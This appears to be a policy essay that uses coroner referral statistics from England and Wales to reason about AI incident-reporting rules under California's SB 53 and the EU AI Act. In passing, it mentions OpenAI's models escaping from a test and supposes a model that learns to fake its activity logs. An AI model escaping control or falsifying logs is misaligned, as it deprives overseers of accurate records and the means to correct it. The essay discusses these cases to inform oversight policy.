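Under an open-ended duty to report, cautious people might report everything and overwhelm officials, while people with something to hide might treat the loose wording as permission to report nothing. Doctors in England and Wales have worked under an open-ended duty since October 2019, and the government counts their referrals every year. Those figures are good evidence about over-reporting but patchy evidence about whether doctors withhold cases they should report.

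### Referrals fell under open wording

People reported 147,814 deaths to coroners in 2025, the lowest number since the annual series began in 1995, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Coroners statistics 2025* (2026). These were 26% of registered deaths, so the Coroners' Society's figure of about a third is out of date.

The number of deaths referred to coroners peaked at 241,211 in 2016 and then fell every year until 2021. In the middle of that period, doctors came under a statutory duty to refer deaths on mere suspicion, under an open-ended list of triggers. This is the sort of wording critics expect to increase referrals sharply. Yet referrals fell even in 2020, when the pandemic pushed registered deaths up to 607,922.

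However, the 2019 change was smaller than a switch from a closed list to an open one. Doctors had been reporting deaths for years without a statutory duty, and the registrars' list was already open-ended. Some hospitals had also just begun to use medical examiners. So we cannot tell from the figures what would happen if a country with a closed list opened it, but they do make it hard to argue that open wording always raises the annual number of reports.

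### What changed after September 2024

The biggest recent fall came after medical examiners began checking every death that no coroner was investigating. The table compares 2024, when the new system applied for only the last 16 weeks, with 2025. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the Ministry's percentages.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths reported to coroners | 174,878 | 147,814 | down 15% |
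| Share of registered deaths | 31% | 26% | down 5 points |
| Post-mortem examinations | 81,185 | 75,852 | down 7% |
| Inquests opened | 36,661 | 35,989 | down 2% |
| Cases with neither a post-mortem nor an inquest | about 73,000 | 52,036 | down 29% |
| Inquests that found natural causes | about 4,900 | 3,729 | down 24% |

The Ministry of Justice had reported a year earlier that referrals in 2024 were already 20,121 lower than in 2023. Over the two years, referrals fell by about 24%, while the number of registered deaths barely changed.

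The open-ended entries on the doctors' list stayed as broad as before. The main difference was that a doctor who was unsure about a death could now consult a senior colleague, who had to look at the case anyway. The definition of an attending practitioner, a more precise part of the rules, was also broadened. This let more doctors certify deaths, so fewer deaths should have gone to the coroner merely because no suitable doctor was available. The Ministry names this as one of the aims of the reform, but its statistics do not separate the effect of the new definition from that of the senior colleague's involvement. This small technical change may have removed thousands of referrals, with no change to the word "unnatural".

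The rest of the table suggests that the deaths doctors and medical examiners stopped referring were mostly ones that did not need an inquest. There were about 27,000 fewer referrals in 2025, and cases that needed neither a post-mortem nor an inquest fell by about 21,000. The number of inquests hardly changed, so inquests rose from 21% to 24% of referrals, the highest share since 1995. Inquests that found natural causes fell by roughly 1,200, while those that reached any other conclusion rose by about 700, although many of those deaths happened in earlier years.

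The Royal College of Pathologists (2026) credits medical examiners with "fewer and more accurate referrals". The College trains medical examiners, so it is hardly neutral, but the inquest figures support its claim. Coroners' statistics don't include deaths that both the doctor and the examiner wrongly accepted as natural, so the figures can't rule out such errors.

An AI agency that receives too many pointless reports could put a knowledgeable person between itself and the companies before it considers narrowing the triggers.

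### One list, very different rates

Every doctor in England and Wales uses the same list of criteria for referring deaths to the coroner, but the share of deaths reported ranges from 13% in Rutland and North Leicestershire to 54% in Inner North London.

Some of this variation comes from how deaths are counted. If a woman from a village dies in a city hospital and her death is referred, it counts towards the city's referrals but towards her home area's registered deaths. An area with large hospitals can therefore appear to refer a far larger share of its deaths than it does. The City of London has so few residents and so many commuters that its referrals exceed 100% of its registered deaths, and the Ministry leaves it out of the comparison.

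Coroners' own decisions differ almost as much, and that problem does not affect these figures because both numbers come from the coroners. In 2025, 12% of referrals led to an inquest in Inner West London, compared with 47% in Manchester South. The share of referrals that led to a post-mortem ranged from 24% in the City of London to 74% in Surrey. Local differences in how people die must explain part of this, and the Ministry of Justice warns against direct comparisons. But the coroner service evidently thinks practice varies too, since consistency between areas is one of the two main themes of the Ministry of Justice's *Chief Coroner's Annual Report 2025* (2026).

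These figures don't show which areas refer the right cases. A low rate might mean that local doctors are missing cases, or that they are good at recognising those that don't need a coroner. An AI agency would have the same difficulty if one developer sent it 90 reports a year and a similar developer sent 9. The gap would justify visiting both companies but would not be grounds for fining either.

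### Checking reports against a second list

Coroners' figures omit deaths that doctors should have referred but did not. For most kinds of death, nobody keeps a separate count that would reveal these omissions. Deaths in state detention are an exception, because the bodies responsible for detention also count them.

Coroners recorded 392 deaths in prison custody in 2025, and the prison service recorded 394. The Ministry attributes the difference to timing, since a death in late December may reach the coroner in January. In 2024, the coroners' total was about 20 higher than the prison service's. Even so, if prisons had stopped reporting a large share of deaths, officials would have noticed.

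The figures for deaths of people detained under the Mental Health Act are further apart. Coroners recorded 183 in 2025, while the Care Quality Commission, which regulates health services in England, recorded 253 in the financial year 2024/25. The gap is a reason to compare the individual records, but it doesn't prove that anyone failed to report a death, because the two periods overlap by only three months and the two bodies may not count the same deaths.

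Such a comparison is possible because detention is a plain fact that somebody else records. "Neglect" is on the same list, but no other office keeps a register of deaths from neglect. So besides giving fair notice, naming items sometimes lets an outsider check whether people have reported them. An AI law could use this by naming some events that leave a record elsewhere, such as a lawsuit over a death or a break-in that the victim has to report as a data breach. An agency could then search court filings and breach notices for incidents that no developer had reported.

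### How companies find a way round

Doctors rarely gain much by not reporting a death to the coroner. Companies may avoid a lawsuit or bad press by not reporting an incident, so they have more reason to look for gaps in the wording.

KQED points out that California requires hacked companies to disclose breaches, but had no comparable rule for public disclosure when OpenAI's models escaped from their test. Wei and Heim review a study by Kesari (2023), which found that companies used an exemption for encrypted data in data breach laws to avoid reporting breaches. Where states closed the exemption, consumer complaints fell by 13.1%.

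The exemption makes sense because a thief cannot read encrypted data without the key. But if a thief copies a shop's encrypted customer file and also steals the key, the thief can read every record. If the law exempts encrypted data without mentioning keys, the shop can still argue that it has nothing to report. The fall in complaints is indirect evidence about reporting, since companies may instead have protected their data better once they could no longer rely on the exemption. Either way, customers seem to have been better off without the exemption.

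SB 53 exempts deception from reporting when it occurs in a test designed to elicit it. Because the tests are its own, a developer that wanted to avoid a report could describe a test's purpose very broadly afterwards. Lawmakers could make this harder by applying the exemption only if the developer wrote down, before the test began, what behaviour the test was meant to produce.

Pecht and colleagues (2005), also included in Wei and Heim's review, describe how carmakers exploited unclear duties to report defects. Companies have therefore used both a specific exemption and a vague duty to avoid reporting, so neither drafting style alone explains why reporting succeeds or fails.

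Vague wording is different from open-ended wording. "Loss of control" is vague even though it is an item on a closed list. An unknown-cause trigger is open-ended, but it can be fairly clear if the law specifies how complete an explanation must be. Companies can most easily leave incidents unreported when they interpret the wording alone and nobody checks, and a closed list may contain several phrases that allow this.

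The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body for frontier AI developers, wants "clearly scoped definitions of reportable events" and notes that not every anomaly or near miss will meet the threshold for a formal report. The experience with carmakers supports clear definitions but not a high threshold, because a law can state clearly that near misses are reportable.

SB 53 also uses different wording for companies and for their employees. It protects certain employees who disclose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the company does not have to report such a danger to the Office of Emergency Services. Suppose a safety engineer finds that a new model will help almost anyone make a nerve agent, but nobody has yet used it to do so. The law may protect her if she tells the authorities,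 even though it does not require her employer to tell them.

### The same intrusion under two laws

The Hugging Face intrusion allows a rough comparison of the California and EU wordings, because OpenAI was subject to both. California officials said the intrusion fell below SB 53's threshold. OpenAI did notify the EU's AI Office, although only the European Commission's non-binding guidelines clearly include such a break-in in the EU's definition. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says the guidelines still matter, because only the Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models.

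It is plausible that ambiguous wording, read broadly by the regulator, produced a report where a high threshold did not, but one case cannot establish this. OpenAI had signed the EU's code of practice, and a spokesperson said the company had also been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities, so it might have told the AI Office regardless of how the rules were worded. At least in this case, the uncertainty in Europe did not stop OpenAI from reporting.

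### What California has received

California has not published how many reports it has received under SB 53, and officials gave no count at the August hearing. According to Mission Local, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said at the hearing that it was "no secret" that none of the frontier companies met the law's thresholds for an incident report when it passed. If she was right, legislators had no reason to expect many reports in the first year.

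The office is due to report the first official figures by 1 January 2027, according to *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the State of California's register of reports that agencies owe the Legislature. The timing is convenient because legislators have promised a package of AI safety bills as soon as they are back in session (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*).

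The office's report will cover critical safety incidents that it has reviewed, and a single total would be hard to interpret. It may include reports from the public that the office chose to review, so a high number might mostly reflect public submissions. SB 53, in the text that Counsel Stack reproduces, also encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving less capable models. If the office counted those reports separately, legislators could see how many incidents developers report voluntarily. A count of reports rejected because the event did not qualify would also help, since a large number would suggest that developers find the definition confusing or are erring on the side of disclosure.

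### How many reports for one important event

The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* lists triage, or how officials sort incident reports by urgency, among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. It also calls for the state to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. These aims conflict if officials must read every report in full, because a wider reporting duty then adds a full day's work for each extra report. They are much easier to reconcile if sorting takes little work.

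Coroners sort referrals in stages. In 2025, they dealt with 35% without a post-mortem or an inquest. About 40% had a post-mortem but no inquest, and only 24% went on to an inquest. An inquest takes about 31 weeks on average from the report of the death. Coroners issued only 654 reports that year to warn others and prevent future deaths, or about one for every 226 deaths referred to them.

A hypothetical AI agency can illustrate how staging changes the burden. Suppose that ten frontier developers have a total of ten important events a year. An event is important if it would lead an official to warn other companies or demand a change. The other assumptions are as follows.

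- Under narrow wording, the developers send 4 reports, and 2 of them concern important events.
- Under broad wording, they send 800 reports, and 8 concern important events. Nobody recognises the other two events. One in a hundred is close to the share of major harms in the hospital study that Wei and Heim cite.
- A detailed report takes 40 hours to write and 10 hours to read. A short notice takes 2 hours to write and half an hour to read.
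- If short notices come first, officials ask for a detailed report on 40 of the 800. Those 40 include 7 of the 8 important events.

| | Narrow wording, detailed reports | Broad wording, detailed reports | Broad wording, short notice first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 4 | 800 | 800 |
| Important events found | 2 | 8 | 7 |
| Reports received per important event found | 2 | 100 | 114 |
| Officials' reading time | 40 hours | 8,000 hours | 800 hours |
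| Developers' writing time | 160 hours | 32,000 hours | 3,200 hours |

If an official works 1,600 hours a year, reading 800 detailed reports would take five officials a full year. If developers sent short notices first, one official could do the reading in half a year. Each developer would spend 320 hours on reports, or about two months of one employee's time, which is a small burden for a company that trains frontier models.

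Narrow wording still requires by far the least reading per important event, at 20 hours. But it catches only two such events, and under a law like SB 53 both would probably involve a death, so officials might have heard about them anyway. Broad wording with short notices catches five more for an extra 760 hours of reading, or about 150 hours each. The extra reading seems justified if one of the five involves a model that has learned to fake its activity logs.

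The reading time follows a simple formula:

reading time = number of reports × (time per notice + share followed up × time per detailed report)

In the example, that is 800 × (0.5 + 0.05 × 10), or 800 hours, split equally between notices and follow-ups. If important events were as rare among reports as prevention reports are among coroners' referrals, the agency would receive about 1,800 notices for the same 8 events. Handling them would take about 1,800 hours, slightly more than one official has. With 8,000 notices, the agency would need five officials, the same as for 800 detailed reports. A short first notice therefore lets this agency handle ten times as many reports with the same staff, but the number of reports still matters. Developers may also send more notices because each one takes little effort.

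The least certain assumption is that officials can spot 7 of the 8 important events by reading half a page about each. If they spotted only 2, the broad duty would find no more than the narrow one while requiring twenty times as much reading. Checking a random sample of the notices they set aside would not help much, because a sample of 20 would miss a single important event among 760 notices about 97% of the time. A second official who reread all 760 would be much more likely to find it, but this would take 380 hours.

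The questions on the notice also affect what gets reported. In a short statement like the one SB 53 requires, the developer of the pharmacy chain's model could truthfully write that some standing orders were cancelled over a weekend and restored on Monday. An official with 800 notices to read would probably move on. If the form also asked who could have been hurt and whether anyone had established the cause, the developer would have to mention the insulin.
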